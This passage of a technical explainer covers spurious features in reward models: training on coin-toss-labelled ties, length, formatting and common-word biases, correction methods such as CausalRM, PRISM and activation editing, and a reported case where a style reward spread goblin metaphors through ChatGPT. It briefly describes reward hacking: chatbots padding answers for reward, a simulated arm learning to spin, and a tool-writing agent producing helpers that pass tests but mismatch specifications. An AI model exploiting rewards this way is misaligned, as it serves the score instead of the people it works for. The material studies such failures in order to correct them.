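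The amplification can be large. Suppose that β = 1, both features have average squared differences of 1, their average product is 0.9 and both means are 0.4. The condition requires the irrelevant feature to have a mean of 0.36, so the excess is only 0.04. Dividing this by 1 − 0.9² = 0.19 and multiplying by 2 gives the irrelevant feature a spurious weight of 0.42. The relevant feature also gets a weight of 0.42, but it would have got 0.8 if the condition had held.

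### Why more data does not help

The learned weights depend only on μ and Σ, which describe the source of the data, so more pairs from the same source give a more precise estimate of the same wrong weights.

Moya and colleagues make this exact by splitting a model's shortfall in use, relative to the best possible weights, into an estimation term and a shift term. The estimation term comes from the finite sample and shrinks roughly as 1/√n for n training pairs, apart from a small contribution from regularisation. The shift term is the shortfall that would remain with infinitely many training pairs. The proof assumes that score differences stay small and that the pairs seen in use don't vary too differently from the training pairs.

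A spurious weight does no harm as long as the features occur together as they did in training. In the example above, the winner's average lead over the loser is 0.42 × 0.4 + 0.42 × 0.4 = 0.34. If the irrelevant feature's mean changes from 0.4 to −0.4, the lead becomes 0.42 × 0.4 − 0.42 × 0.4 = 0, and the better option has no advantage on average. If the mean is instead 0, the relevant feature still contributes a lead of 0.17, but the irrelevant one adds noise to every comparison.

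### Coin tosses as training labels

To counteract spurious weights, Moya and colleagues add ties to the training data. The two options in a tie have the same relevant features but different irrelevant ones, and the researchers label one the winner by coin toss. They then train the model on ties and ordinary pairs with the same loss.

Choosing the winner of a tie by coin flip corrects a model that scores one of the two options higher. Suppose a model scores the hotel with the larger lobby two units higher than the other, so it predicts an 88% chance that this hotel wins. If the coin flip picks that hotel, the update raises the score difference with a strength of only 0.12, because the model already predicted that result. If it picks the other hotel, the update lowers the difference with a strength of 0.88. On average, the updates lower the difference until it reaches zero. Always labelling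 the same kind of option as the winner would instead teach the model a new bias.

If α is the share of ordinary pairs, the solution becomes

θ = (2α/β) · Σ_mix⁻¹ · μ, where Σ_mix = α·Σ + (1 − α)·Σ_tie.

Ties add nothing to μ, because the coin tosses cancel out. They add to Σ only in the block for irrelevant features, because the relevant features don't differ. In the running example, suppose 25% of the training pairs are ties, with an average squared difference of 1 in the irrelevant feature. The two equations are then

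0.75·θ_c + 0.675·θ_s = 0.6,
0.675·θ_c + 1·θ_s = 0.6.

Their solution is θ_c = 0.66 and θ_s = 0.15. The table shows the same calculation for other shares of ties. It also gives the winner's average lead in training and after the irrelevant feature's mean changes sign.

| Share of ties | Relevant weight | Spurious weight | Lead in training | Lead after the reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.00 |
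| 10% | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.12 |
| 25% | 0.66 | 0.15 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| 50% | 0.74 | 0.07 | 0.32 | 0.27 |

The ties shift weight back to the relevant feature, so the lead in training hardly changes. They work well here because, in the ordinary pairs, only 19% of the irrelevant feature's variation is independent of the relevant feature. In the ties, all of it is independent, so even a few ties help the learner tell the two features apart. Ties serve the same purpose as the pairs in the shop where the peanuts did not come in the red packet, except that nobody has to find out which option people prefer.

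When there are several irrelevant features, the proof that ties reduce spurious weight needs an extra assumption. This assumption rules out ties that strengthen the pull towards irrelevant features through those features' correlations with relevant ones.

### From linear models to hotels

In linear models with five relevant and five irrelevant features, ties reduced the spurious weight by the amount the theory predicted. When the irrelevant features vary five times as much in ties as in ordinary pairs, the formula predicts that 10% ties cut the spurious weight to 64% of its original size and 50% ties to 17%. In a related test, the relevant weights moved about 80% of the way towards the values they would have had in a model trained without the irrelevant features. Ties whose relevant features differed slightly also worked.

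The researchers passed all the features through a fixed random network before giving them to the neural network, so the model never received relevant and irrelevant features separately. When trained on ordinary pairs alone, the model predicted about 25% of preferences correctly after the researchers reversed the correlation, and this stayed roughly the same as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs. When a quarter of the training pairs were ties, accuracy rose to about 70%, but only with the larger training sets.

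In the hotel benchmark, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model from Meta, reads descriptions of two hotels and picks one for a traveller. A program computes each hotel's utility from its price, distance, star rating and the amenities the traveller needs, and labels the hotel with the higher utility as the winner. Seven other fields don't affect the utility: street number, floor, building age, renovation year, chain tier, lobby size and number of employees. In training, they have a 0.99 correlation with the utility. In the tests, this correlation stays the same, disappears or reverses.

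The researchers fine-tuned the model on 5,000 ordinary pairs, either alone or with enough ties added to make up 30% of the data. The hotels in each tie had nearly equal utility. In informative ties, one hotel, chosen at random, got the best values in all seven fields and the other got the worst. In uninformative ties, the fields followed the small difference in utility, so the two hotels' values seldom differed much.

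| Training data | Same relationship | No relationship | Reversed relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs only | 92% | 74% | 64% |
| With uninformative ties | 91% | 82% | 77% |
| With ties, 10% of them informative | 91% | 84% | 82% |
| With ties, 25% of them informative | 89% | 83% | 83% |
| With informative ties | 92% | 83% | 87% |

All the tie-trained models were trained on the same number of pairs, so the extra data can't explain why those given informative ties scored ten points higher under the reversal than those given uninformative ones. In a separate test that varied the share of ties, accuracy under the reversal rose from 64% with no ties to 86% when half the data were ties. The first 10% of ties accounted for about half of the gain.

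In the last row, accuracy is higher when the relationship reverses than when it disappears. The model probably still gives the seven fields a little weight. When they all reverse, they reduce the better hotel's lead by a predictable amount, which the relevant features can outweigh. When they are random, they sometimes favour the worse hotel strongly enough to change the result.

### Finding real ties

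The hardest practical problem in training on ties is finding them. The hotel experiments avoid it because each hotel's utility is known, so a program can construct ties. Nobody can look up the true quality of two chatbot answers, and critics have asked where the ties would come from. The researchers concede that the method does not solve this, but reply that near-ties are good enough as long as the answers differ much less in quality than in irrelevant features.

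A more serious objection is that the judge who picks the ties may share the bias. Suppose a judge values two points of polish as much as one point of substance. If one answer has two more points of polish and the other has one more point of substance, that judge will call them a tie. Training a model to score them equally teaches it the same trade-off. The researchers accept that tie training can't make a model better than the judge who finds the ties. But if annotators label the ordinary pairs quickly and someone checks the ties carefully, training on the ties can still reduce the weight the model gives to features that only impress people at a glance.

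Another objection is that adding ties only weakens the correlation in the data, which a developer could do more directly by collecting pairs in which the better answer has less of the irrelevant feature. The researchers agree that each such pair corrects more than a tie does. However, developers can collect these pairs only for features they can name, while a varied set of ties also reduces the weight on features nobody has thought of.

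Labelling two nearly equal answers by coin toss avoids a bias that can arise when a developer asks annotators which one is slightly better. Irrelevant features are most likely to sway a judge when the difference in quality is small. If annotators usually pick the more polished answer, their labels will raise the weight on polish.

### Choosing the most useful ties

Some ties are much more useful for training a model than others. If a model already gives both options the same score, training on that tie changes nothing. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from October, develops two ways to pick the most useful ties from a large pool. Both start with a model trained only on ordinary pairs.

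The first method predicts how much adding one tie to the training data would reduce spurious reliance, measured as the average squared contribution of irrelevant features to the score difference in a pair. The prediction has two factors. The first is how strongly the tie pushes on the model's weights. This is proportional to tanh(m/2), where m is the tie's score difference, and tanh(m/2) levels off at 1 for large differences. The second is how much that push reduces spurious reliance once all the weights have adjusted. This factor can be negative, so some ties increase spurious reliance. In linear models, the method correctly predicted the direction of the change for 99.8% of ties.

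Calculating influence takes a lot of computation for a language model, because it requires a gradient for every tie and an estimate of the curvature of the loss. The second method only runs the model on each tie and keeps the ties with the largest score differences, whichever option scores higher. If the differences in irrelevant features follow a bell-shaped distribution with the same pattern of correlations as in the ordinary pairs, a tie's expected benefit is proportional to m·tanh(m/2), where m is the score difference. The expected benefit of a tie with a score difference of 2 is then about 12 times that of a tie with a difference of 0.5.

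In linear models, 100 ties chosen by score difference reduced the effect of a reversal as much as about 300 random ones. The researchers then tested language models on a new version of the hotel task and on a task with emojis. Each pair in the emoji task has a safe answer, which always wins, and a harmful one. The researchers inserted small blue diamonds into the answers, usually putting more in the safe one in training and fewer in the tests. To make a tie, they paired the safe answer with a copy that had no diamonds.

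The table shows accuracy after the correlation reversed. All models trained on 5,000 ordinary pairs as well as the ties.

| Model and task | 500 random ties | 500 ties with the largest score differences | All 2,000 ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, hotels | 74.6% | 92.1% | 95.3% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, emojis | 59.3% | 68.4% | 75.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, hotels | 27.2% | 62.6% | about 82% |
| Qwen3-4B, emojis | 63.4% | 71.1% | about 80% |

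Without ties, Llama scored 30.5% on the hotel task and Qwen, a larger model from Alibaba, scored 12.7%. The Qwen results come from a single run. The influence method that needs more compute did about as well as the one that needs less on hotels with Llama, and somewhat worse on emojis.

Accuracy when the correlation is reversed can mislead, because a model that had learned to prefer small lobbies would also score well. The researchers therefore tested the models with no correlation, where a preference in either direction only adds noise. On the hotel task, Llama reached 92.9% accuracy with 500 selected ties and 85.7% with 500 random ones, so selecting ties reduced the reliance on irrelevant fields rather than reversing it.

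The irrelevant fields were useful to these models in training because each hotel's utility now included a random amount that never appeared in its description, and the seven fields usually tracked the total. A large lobby was therefore evidence of quality that the model could not observe in any other way. This breaks the condition for zero spurious weight, as noisy measurements do.

Removing a useful clue can reduce accuracy on data that resemble the training set. With all 2,000 ties, Llama's accuracy on such data fell from 96.1% to 92.6% on the emoji task but stayed at about 98% on hotels.

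The starting point for training also matters. When the researchers continued training the existing hotel model with all the ties added, its accuracy with no correlation rose from 73.4% to 86.9%, but its measured reliance on the irrelevant fields also rose slightly. A model retrained from the original Llama reached 95.8%, and its reliance on those fields almost disappeared.

Retraining limits how much work selection saves. Using all the ties means training once on 7,000 pairs. Selecting 500 means training on 5,000 pairs to get the scores and then on 5,500, which is more work unless the first model already exists. That model usually would exist if a developer noticed the problem in a finished model. Selection could save more work if people had to check each tie, since they would check only the selected ones.

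Such checks would be important with real answers. In these experiments a program changed only the irrelevant features, so a large score difference had to come from them. In a pool of real answers, a large score difference may mean that one answer is better. Choosing the largest differences would then favour pairs that aren't really ties, and training on them with random labels would reduce the weight on the features people care about. Moya and colleagues tested selection only on pools made by changing a known irrelevant feature, and they leave open how to build a useful pool when nobody knows which feature is causing the problem.

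## Length, style and word frequency in language-model reward models

Training on ties is easiest when a developer already knows which feature is irrelevant. For chatbots, the best-known candidate is length. Some reward models score a long answer above a shorter one that is just as good, and a chatbot trained on their scores learns to pad its answers.

### How longer answers gained reward

In preference data, longer answers often win because they contain more of what people want, such as a useful example or a step the shorter answer leaves out. Length is much easier for a network to detect than a good explanation, so a reward model may put some weight on length itself.

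Even a small weight can cause problems, as it did when the simulated reaching arm learned to spin. If a reward model adds 0.5 units of reward per 1,000 characters, a typical 200-character difference between two responses changes their comparison by only 0.1 units, but a chatbot gains 1.5 units by writing 3,000 extra characters.

Length bias dates from the early years of RLHF. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal et al., 2025) describes earlier cases in which models learned only to write longer answers. Other researchers traced this to the reward models. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk et al., 2025) reports that length bias generally appeared even after developers had balanced their data.

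Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, measured a rank correlation of 0.61 between answer length and score in a reward model that the OpenAssistant project released in 2023. Squaring this suggests that roughly 37% of the variation in the model's ranking is associated with length, though some of that may be because longer answers have better content.

To calculate the share of an RLHF gain that comes from length, a developer has to compare answers of the same length before and after training. Suppose short answers score 1.0 and long ones 2.0. Training raises both scores by 0.1 and increases the share of long answers from 20% to 80%. The average score rises from 1.2 to 1.9, and 0.6 of that 0.7 gain comes from writing longer answers.

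### Newer reward models that penalise length

In *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025) still found a strong correlation between length and score in a standard reward model based on Llama 3.1. But the correlation doesn't show how the model would score two answers with the same content but different lengths.

Fein and colleagues tested this with school maths problems. For each problem they generated a correct solution, averaging 171 words, and an incorrect one, averaging 184. They then had a language model expand the correct solution to an average of 477 words. An unbiased reward model would prefer the correct solution to the incorrect one equally often whether or not the correct one had been expanded.

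All five reward models tested had a significant length bias, but in different directions. The OpenAssistant model did no better than chance at choosing a correct solution over an incorrect one when the correct solution was concise, but usually chose the correct one when it was verbose. Several newer models did worse when the correct solution was long. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected. An annotator may reasonably dislike padding, but not enough to prefer a wrong answer.

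Skywork-Llama-8B, one of the newer models, gave longer answers higher scores overall on the RewardBench 2 test set, with a rank correlation of 0.27 between length and score. On the maths problems, however, it penalised verbosity. A developer who saw only the correlation would have added a length penalty and worsened the model's real bias against verbosity.

### Three situations that look the same

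Annotators can choose longer answers more often even if they don't care about length, just as shoppers bought more red packets without caring about colour. Pairs of answers with equally good content can distinguish the three situations in the table. The percentages there are illustrative.

| Situation | Annotators pick the longer of two equally good answers | Reward model's prediction | What to correct |
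|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators like length | 70% | 70% | The instructions to annotators, if anything |
| Length accompanies better content | 50% | 50% | Nothing |
| The reward model overweights length | 50% | 70% | The reward model or its training data |

If annotators really prefer longer answers, a reward model that favours length has learned their preferences correctly, and the developer may decide to respect them. If the preference for length seems to be a snap judgement that annotators would reject after reading both answers properly, the remedy is more careful feedback, because more comparisons of the same kind would only confirm that judgement.

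If longer answers tend to have better content, they should score higher on average, and removing the correlation between length and score would penalise thoroughness. A reward model needs correcting only if it puts too much weight on length. One way to correct it is to train it on pairs that separate length from content.

The situations can also occur together. If annotators pick the longer of two equally good answers 55% of the time and the reward model predicts 70%, the log-odds of picking the longer answer are 0.20 for the annotators and 0.85 for the model. The correction should remove the difference of 0.65 and keep the annotators' 0.20.

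Matched pairs are hard to make for open-ended questions because a longer answer usually says something extra. Fein and colleagues largely avoided this difficulty by using maths, where padding a correct solution leaves it correct. They acknowledge that the trade-off is harder to measure outside maths.

### Formatting, hedging and familiar prose

Reward models also respond to presentation. RM-Bench, a test set for reward models, pairs correct answers with incorrect ones and varies their style. The correct answer tends to be better formatted than the incorrect one in the easy pairs and worse formatted in the hard pairs. In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) examined six reward models, whose accuracy averaged 88% on the easy pairs and 46% on the hard ones. In a separate test, they added a few polite phrases to the rejected answers, and one model's accuracy fell from 65.5% to 61.0%.

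In the tests by Fein and colleagues, opening a correct answer with the hedge "I'm not entirely sure" also reduced the reward models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%. Their scores correlated weakly with how closely a text resembled the writing of particular language models. These correlations averaged about 0.1, but some reached 0.2 to 0.4.

Irrelevant features in the training data don't always reduce accuracy. Shuieh and colleagues planted words, dates and other irrelevant patterns in 10% or 90% of training examples. Accuracy often fell at the higher share, but in some maths tasks it held steady or rose. On questions about a document, models trained to imitate the preferred answers scored about 0.40 to 0.48, while models trained with DPO or a related preference method scored about 0.30 to 0.34. The researchers suspect that preference training puts too much emphasis on whatever distinguishes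 preferred answers from rejected ones.

### Common words and the pretraining leak

Christian and colleagues looked for biases without specifying them in advance. They used ten open reward models to score every possible one-token answer to a question such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A token is a word or a piece of one, and the models' vocabularies contain roughly 128,000 or 256,000 of them. The researchers repeated this with "best" and "worst" in the question, then used regression to compare each word's score with the logarithm of its frequency in English.

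Common words tended to score higher. This may partly be because positive words are more common in English and are sensible answers to two of the three questions. The researchers therefore repeated the regression controlling for each word's sentiment, which compares common and rare words that are about equally positive. The table shows how many of the ten models had a significantly positive slope.

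| Question | Without the control | With the control |
|---|---|---|
| Best thing ever | 10 | 2 |
| Greatest thing ever | 8 | 5 |
| Worst thing ever | 7 | 8 |

Sentiment therefore explains much of the preference for common words for "best" and some of it for "greatest". For "worst", controlling for sentiment increases the measured preference, probably because positive words are common but make bad answers to that question, which had hidden part of the preference.

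Christian and colleagues suggest that the preference for common words comes from pretraining. A reward model usually starts as a language model that has learned to predict text, so it already assigns high probabilities to common words. Preference training may not fully separate likely text from good text. They did not test this explanation, and annotators might also prefer text with common words because it is easy to read.

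If the leak is real, RLHF could amplify it. Developers usually penalise a chatbot for drifting from the original model. Under that penalty, the best possible chatbot gives an answer the probability

P(answer) ∝ P₀(answer) × exp(r(answer)/β),

where P₀ is its original probability and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the reward contains an unwanted term γ·ln P₀(answer). The chatbot's probability then depends on P₀ raised to the power 1 + γ/β. With γ = β, a word that was twice as likely as its rival becomes four times as likely, even if people consider both equally good. Christian and colleagues think the effect may contribute to generic chatbot prose, but they did not measure it in trained chatbots.

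### Subtracting the effect of length

The simplest correction for length is to deduct a fixed amount of reward per character. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) includes a baseline that deducts 0.001 units per character. Adding 1,000 characters to an answer therefore lowers its reward by one unit, enough to turn an even choice into a 73% preference for the shorter answer. The penalty is the same whether the reward model scores longer answers higher or already scores them lower.

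A more flexible method, by Huang and colleagues, estimates the penalty from the scores. It assumes that

observed reward = corrected reward + b(length),

where b depends only on length. Locally weighted regression estimates b by fitting the scores of answers with similar lengths, giving the closest lengths the most influence. The method then subtracts b from each score, so it can follow a curve instead of a straight line and needs no retraining.

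The assumption fails when longer answers tend to have better content. Suppose a reward model is perfect, and content improves by an average of 0.5 units for every 1,000 characters. The regression attributes this improvement to length and subtracts it. If two answers are equally good, the one that is 1,000 characters longer now scores 0.5 lower, so the correction has introduced a bias against length.

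Pooling different questions is also a problem, because difficult ones may get both longer answers and higher scores, while a chatbot only has to choose among answers to the same question. Fein and colleagues point out that removing the correlation between length and score across all questions may not remove it within each one.

### Neutral and rewritten pairs

Developers can instead change the training data so that length no longer predicts which answer is preferred. RRM, a method by Liu and colleagues, adds training examples that target features that raise an answer's score regardless of the question. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) call these features context-free artifacts in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*.

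Developers can create such data by borrowing answers from other questions. If a question about tax is paired with an answer about gardening, the answer keeps its length and formatting but is no longer useful. A developer can compare it with a real answer about tax and label the tax answer as better, even if it is shorter. Two borrowed answers make a neutral pair because neither helps, and training the model to score them equally removes any reward for the longer one. Like other training on ties, this doesn't require developers to list the irrelevant features.

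Its weakness is that the model learns from obviously off-topic answers. A flexible network could learn to ignore length in those answers and still reward it in relevant ones.

Rewritten pairs address this by changing one feature of a relevant answer. A padded answer can be marked as tied with its original, and a padded correct answer can be marked as better than a concise wrong one. The developer has to choose the feature and make sure that nothing else changes. Sun and colleagues used rewritten pairs to locate a bias rather than to retrain a model. They had a language model write answers in Markdown and then strip out the formatting, checked the results with a program, and read 50 pairs themselves.

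Data-based corrections can teach a reward model that short answers are better if the preferred answers in the added or selected examples are mostly short, as the newer reward models in the maths test show.

### Splitting a reward model's representation

Yang and colleagues' method, CausalRM, changes the reward model instead of the examples. A standard reward model turns a question and answer into a list of numbers, h, and calculates the reward from h. CausalRM compresses h into two shorter lists, a "causal" one of 128 numbers and a "non-causal" one of 512. Training then combines four pressures:

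- The reward depends only on the causal list, which has to predict people's choices.
- A second predictor tries to recover those choices from the non-causal list. A step called gradient reversal trains the encoder to make that predictor fail.
- Both lists together must allow the model to reconstruct h, so the encoder can't simply discard information.
- A penalty limits how much information each list carries.

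On maths problems like those in its training data, the reward model picked the better solution 70.1% of the time, compared with 67.9% for a standard one. Chatbots trained on its scores reached 74.0% accuracy, compared with 67.8% for those trained on the standard model's scores.

To measure sensitivity to length, the researchers grouped preferred maths solutions by length and calculated the standard deviation of the groups' average rewards. This was 0.03 for CausalRM, compared with 0.12 for ODIN, which learns separate scores for quality and length, and 0.09 for a method that penalises differences between length groups. Developers had to specify length as the problem for both of those methods. The standard reward model and the other general-purpose methods mostly gave longer solutions lower scores.

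In an experiment with dialogue, the researchers added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of preferred answers and 20% of rejected ones in the training data. When only one answer in a pair had the phrase, it was the preferred one 94% of the time. In the test data, the phrase appeared at random. Compared with training on clean data, accuracy fell by 1.7 points for CausalRM and 11.4 points for the standard model.

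These results are better than the training objective would suggest. The objective separates information that predicts people's choices from information that doesn't, and irrelevant features can also predict choices. Gradient reversal removes from the non-causal list anything that predicts choices. If the added phrase does so, gradient reversal pushes it towards the causal list, where it can affect the reward.

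CausalRM's limits on information may explain part of its robustness, since removing them cut accuracy on the dialogue test from 70.6% to 46.0%. But the limits can't determine which information is relevant, because a short fixed phrase takes little information to encode even if it is irrelevant. CausalRM's success with one phrase and one set of maths problems is therefore weak evidence that it would remove an unknown bias elsewhere.

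### Training for invariance

PRISM, a method by Ye and colleagues, starts from a list of features that should not affect the reward. In their theory, a change in length or tone is a transformation of an answer, and the goal is a reward that stays the same under all such transformations. In practice, a program counts characters and measures the variety of words, while GPT-4o rates features such as sycophancy from 0 to 10.

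PRISM changes the usual training loss in two ways. For a winner w and a loser l, the preference term becomes

−log σ(r(w) − r(l) − λ₁·K).

K measures how similar the two answers are on the listed features. It equals 1 when they match and approaches 0 as they diverge, so the model has to score the answers slightly further apart when length can't explain the choice. The effect is small because λ₁ never exceeds 0.1. If both answers have the same score, a matched pair changes the model only 5% more than a completely mismatched one.

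The other change is a penalty on the squared correlation between the reward and each listed feature, calculated over a batch of answers. This penalty is probably the main reason the final model's scores had almost no correlation with length, tone or sycophancy.

PRISM scored 87.8% on RewardBench, compared with 84.7% for a standard model of the same size and 87.0% for the best rival. On RM-Bench it had the highest average of 13 models, 71.0%, but its lead came from the easier pairs. On the hard pairs, where style favours the wrong answer, it scored 46.9%, and five of the other models did better. The listed features did not include Markdown formatting, which may be why a model whose scores had almost no correlation with length could still score wrong answers higher because of their style.

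Another risk is that the list may include features the reward should depend on. The features that GPT-4o rated included creativity and helpfulness as well as sycophancy, and a reward uncorrelated with helpfulness would be a poor guide for a chatbot.

### Editing a finished reward model

Fein and colleagues remove a bias without retraining. They average the model's internal activations, h, for verbose correct solutions and for concise ones, and subtract one average from the other. The result, scaled to length 1, is a direction p that represents verbosity. They then delete that direction from every answer:

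h_new = h − (p·h)·p.

If the reward is a weighted sum w·h, as it is in most reward models, this is equivalent to replacing the weights w with w − (w·p)·p. Changes along p then no longer affect the reward, even when they reflect better content.

The edit reduced the OpenAssistant model's correlation between length and score from 0.61 to 0.07. It raised the correlation from 0.27 to 0.31 for Skywork-Llama-8B, which penalised verbosity. The edit can therefore correct a bias in either direction, unlike a fixed penalty. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%.

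The researchers also had the models choose among 64 answers to the same question. The average size of the correlation with length fell from 0.10 to 0.04 on general questions, a better result than Huang and colleagues' regression achieved. On maths, the accuracy of the chosen answers rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. The approach failed for sycophancy because removing agreement with wrong suggestions also removed agreement with correct ones or caused other problems.

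Sun and colleagues make a narrower cut with a sparse autoencoder. This is a network that translates a model's activations into a much larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Many of these features have a recognisable meaning, such as the asterisks that mark bold text. SteerRM works in three steps:

1. It runs the reward model on 500 answers with and without Markdown formatting.
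2. It selects the ten features that respond most strongly and consistently to the formatting.
3. It sets those features to zero and translates the result back into activations.

Across six reward models, accuracy rose by an average of 7.3 points on RM-Bench's hard pairs, but fell by 5.1 points on the easy pairs and by 1.0 point on pairs with the same formatting. The gap between easy and hard pairs shrank from about 42 to 30 points, so most of the effect of style remained.

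Subtracting the average difference between formatted and plain activations in several layers was far cruder and left overall accuracy between 48% and 60%. Reusing features across models was also risky. When the researchers applied features found in one model to another, Tulu, its accuracy on hard pairs rose from 34% to 62%, but its accuracy on easy pairs fell from 92% to 54%.

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) uses sparse autoencoders to correct preferences that reverse when answers are paraphrased or given misleading phrases, such as a note that calls a bad answer "helpful and safe". One method switches features off. Another adjusts each score by a small correction based on all the features, trained to restore the right order in manipulated pairs and to stay near zero in ordinary ones. For one Skywork model, the correction repaired 81% of the harmlessness comparisons that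 added phrases had reversed, but only 21% of those that paraphrases had reversed. Switching features off repaired 25% of the comparisons reversed by added phrases and 30% of those reversed by paraphrases.

### When the question needs a long answer

A request for a proof calls for a longer response than a request for a date. A penalty of one unit per 1,000 characters lowers the score of a 3,000-character proof by three units, which may be enough for a one-line assertion to score higher. The table compares the information each method requires and what it risks removing.

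| Correction | Must someone name the feature? | Risk when length is useful |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed length penalty | Yes | Penalises every long answer at the same rate |
| Regression on length | Yes | Removes credit for content that accompanies length |
| Neutral pairs of borrowed answers | No | Low, because length is useless in these pairs |
| Rewritten pairs | Yes | Depends on whether the labels reflect the need for detail |
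| CausalRM | No | Unknown, because nobody chooses what it discards |
| PRISM | Yes | Removes the correlation with length, whatever its cause |
| Deleting a direction | Yes, through examples | Removes content that lies in the same direction |
| Switching off sparse features | Yes, through examples | Removes cues to clarity and structure |

Methods that require developers to name a bias can't catch one like the bias towards common words until somebody discovers it, but developers using methods without this requirement are less able to protect a feature that people want.

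One of the methods Yang and colleagues compared, InfoRM, limits the information in a single list instead of splitting it in two. As training continued, the chatbot that learned from InfoRM's scores often cut its maths solutions short and left out the final answer. Its accuracy was 48.0%, down from 66.9% before RLHF, but the reward model's scores gave no sign of such a collapse.

Some researchers let the correction for length depend on the question. Sun and colleagues cite a method by Bu and colleagues that adjusts the weight on length to the context. *BiasReducer* (2026) likewise criticises earlier editing methods for applying one fixed correction to a prespecified bias. An adaptive correction still needs evidence about when people want detail, such as annotators' comparisons of short and long answers to questions that call for detail and to questions that don't.

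## Why ChatGPT kept mentioning goblins

From GPT-5.1 onwards, OpenAI's models increasingly used goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. Mother Jones' *Sam Altman’s ChatGPT Couldn’t Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026) lists phrases that users reported, including "sensible little goblin" and "tragic little digital swamp creature". OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a reward signal that the company designed to encourage a playful style. A developer listing features that should not affect a reward will think of length and formatting, but is unlikely to think of goblins.

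### The first counts

In November 2025, users complained that GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked to include them in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch of GPT-5.1, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI gives only these relative increases, which it did not find especially alarming at the time.

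Goblin mentions rose more with GPT-5.4, and this time they were concentrated in responses that used the "Nerdy" personality, which users could choose. It gave the model hidden instructions (a system prompt) to be a playful, nerdy mentor and to enjoy the strangeness of the world. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, so an average Nerdy response contained about 78 times as many goblin mentions as an average response without that personality. Still, a third of all mentions came from responses without it.

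The concentration alone doesn't show that a reward caused it. The model was also instructed to use playful language, and people who choose a nerdy chatbot may talk about fantasy games more than others do.

### The same task with and without a goblin

During reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to the same task and reward signals score them. OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that didn't. The signal for the Nerdy personality stood out because it gave higher scores to the answers with those words in 76.2% of the audited datasets.

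Comparing answers only within the same type of task removes one source of error. Suppose a style signal scores every fantasy story 0.8 and every tax answer 0.4, and the word "goblin" appears in 20 of 100 stories and 1 of 100 tax answers. Across all 200 answers, those with the word average 0.78 and those without it average 0.58, even though the word has no effect on the score and the difference within each task is zero.

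The comparison can't hold the rest of the answer fixed. An answer that mentions a goblin probably also contains more metaphors and jokes, and the signal may have rewarded those. To find out, someone would have to replace the goblin with an ordinary word, leave everything else unchanged and score both versions, much as Fein and colleagues did with padded and concise maths solutions. OpenAI reports no such test. The result would affect the remedy, because training on a signal that rewards whimsical imagery in general could replace goblins with another tic. OpenAI later found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become tics, which suggests that the reward favoured more than one or two words.

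The 76.2% figure is also a share of datasets, so it doesn't measure how large the score differences were. Even small differences could have had a large effect. Under the drift penalty from the previous section, if β is 0.05, a bonus of 0.1 makes a word about seven times as likely relative to its alternatives.

Chance is an unlikely explanation. If the signal had no leaning, about half the datasets would favour creature words. A share of 76.2% requires at least 21 datasets (16 of 21), and with 21 independent datasets, a share at least that high would occur by chance about 1.3% of the time. OpenAI picked out this signal because it stood out from others, and if there were 20 signals, the chance of at least one such result would be nearly a quarter. But a chance result would be unlikely to fall on the signal for the personality in which the goblins were concentrated.

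It is less clear whose taste the signal reflected. Mother Jones attributes the high scores to human evaluators, but OpenAI's account doesn't mention any. The scores may have been right for each answer on its own. As OpenAI concedes, one "little goblin" can be charming. It becomes annoying when it appears in conversation after conversation, which a signal that scores answers one at a time can't detect.

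### How the habit spread beyond Nerdy

OpenAI applied the reward only to answers written under the Nerdy prompt. To see whether the habit was spreading, it tracked how often creature words appeared during training, both with and without that prompt. The two rates rose by nearly the same proportion.

A simple model of word choice explains why this could happen. The same network produces answers with and without the Nerdy prompt. If training raises the internal score of "goblin" by δ under every prompt, it multiplies the odds of using the word by exp(δ) in both cases. With δ = ln 4, a rate of 2% with the Nerdy prompt becomes 7.5%, and a rate of 0.1% without it becomes 0.4%. Both rates grow about fourfold, though the word stays much rarer without the prompt.

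The parallel rise doesn't prove that the Nerdy reward caused both increases, since another part of the training could have raised both rates. Repeating the training without that reward would show whether it was responsible. OpenAI reports no such run and says only that the evidence "suggests" transfer.

Rewarding a style can cause more serious problems than unwanted mentions of goblins. *Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a model that learned to write its own software tools. Early in training, code with helper functions passed more tests. The model then began writing elaborate helpers even when the function name in the tool's formal description no longer matched any of them. The problem was barely visible in the overall reward and showed up only in a separate count of mismatched names.

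But habits don't always spread. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) reproduced the goblin habit in small language models through supervised fine-tuning, training them to imitate example answers that each mentioned a goblin. They varied the system prompt that accompanied the examples, then measured how often the model mentioned goblins under that prompt and under others.

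| Goblin training | Goblins under the persona prompt | Goblins under other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| With no system prompt only | 40.2% | 46.4% |
| With a persona prompt only | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| First with no system prompt, then with a persona prompt | 72.8% | 68.0% |

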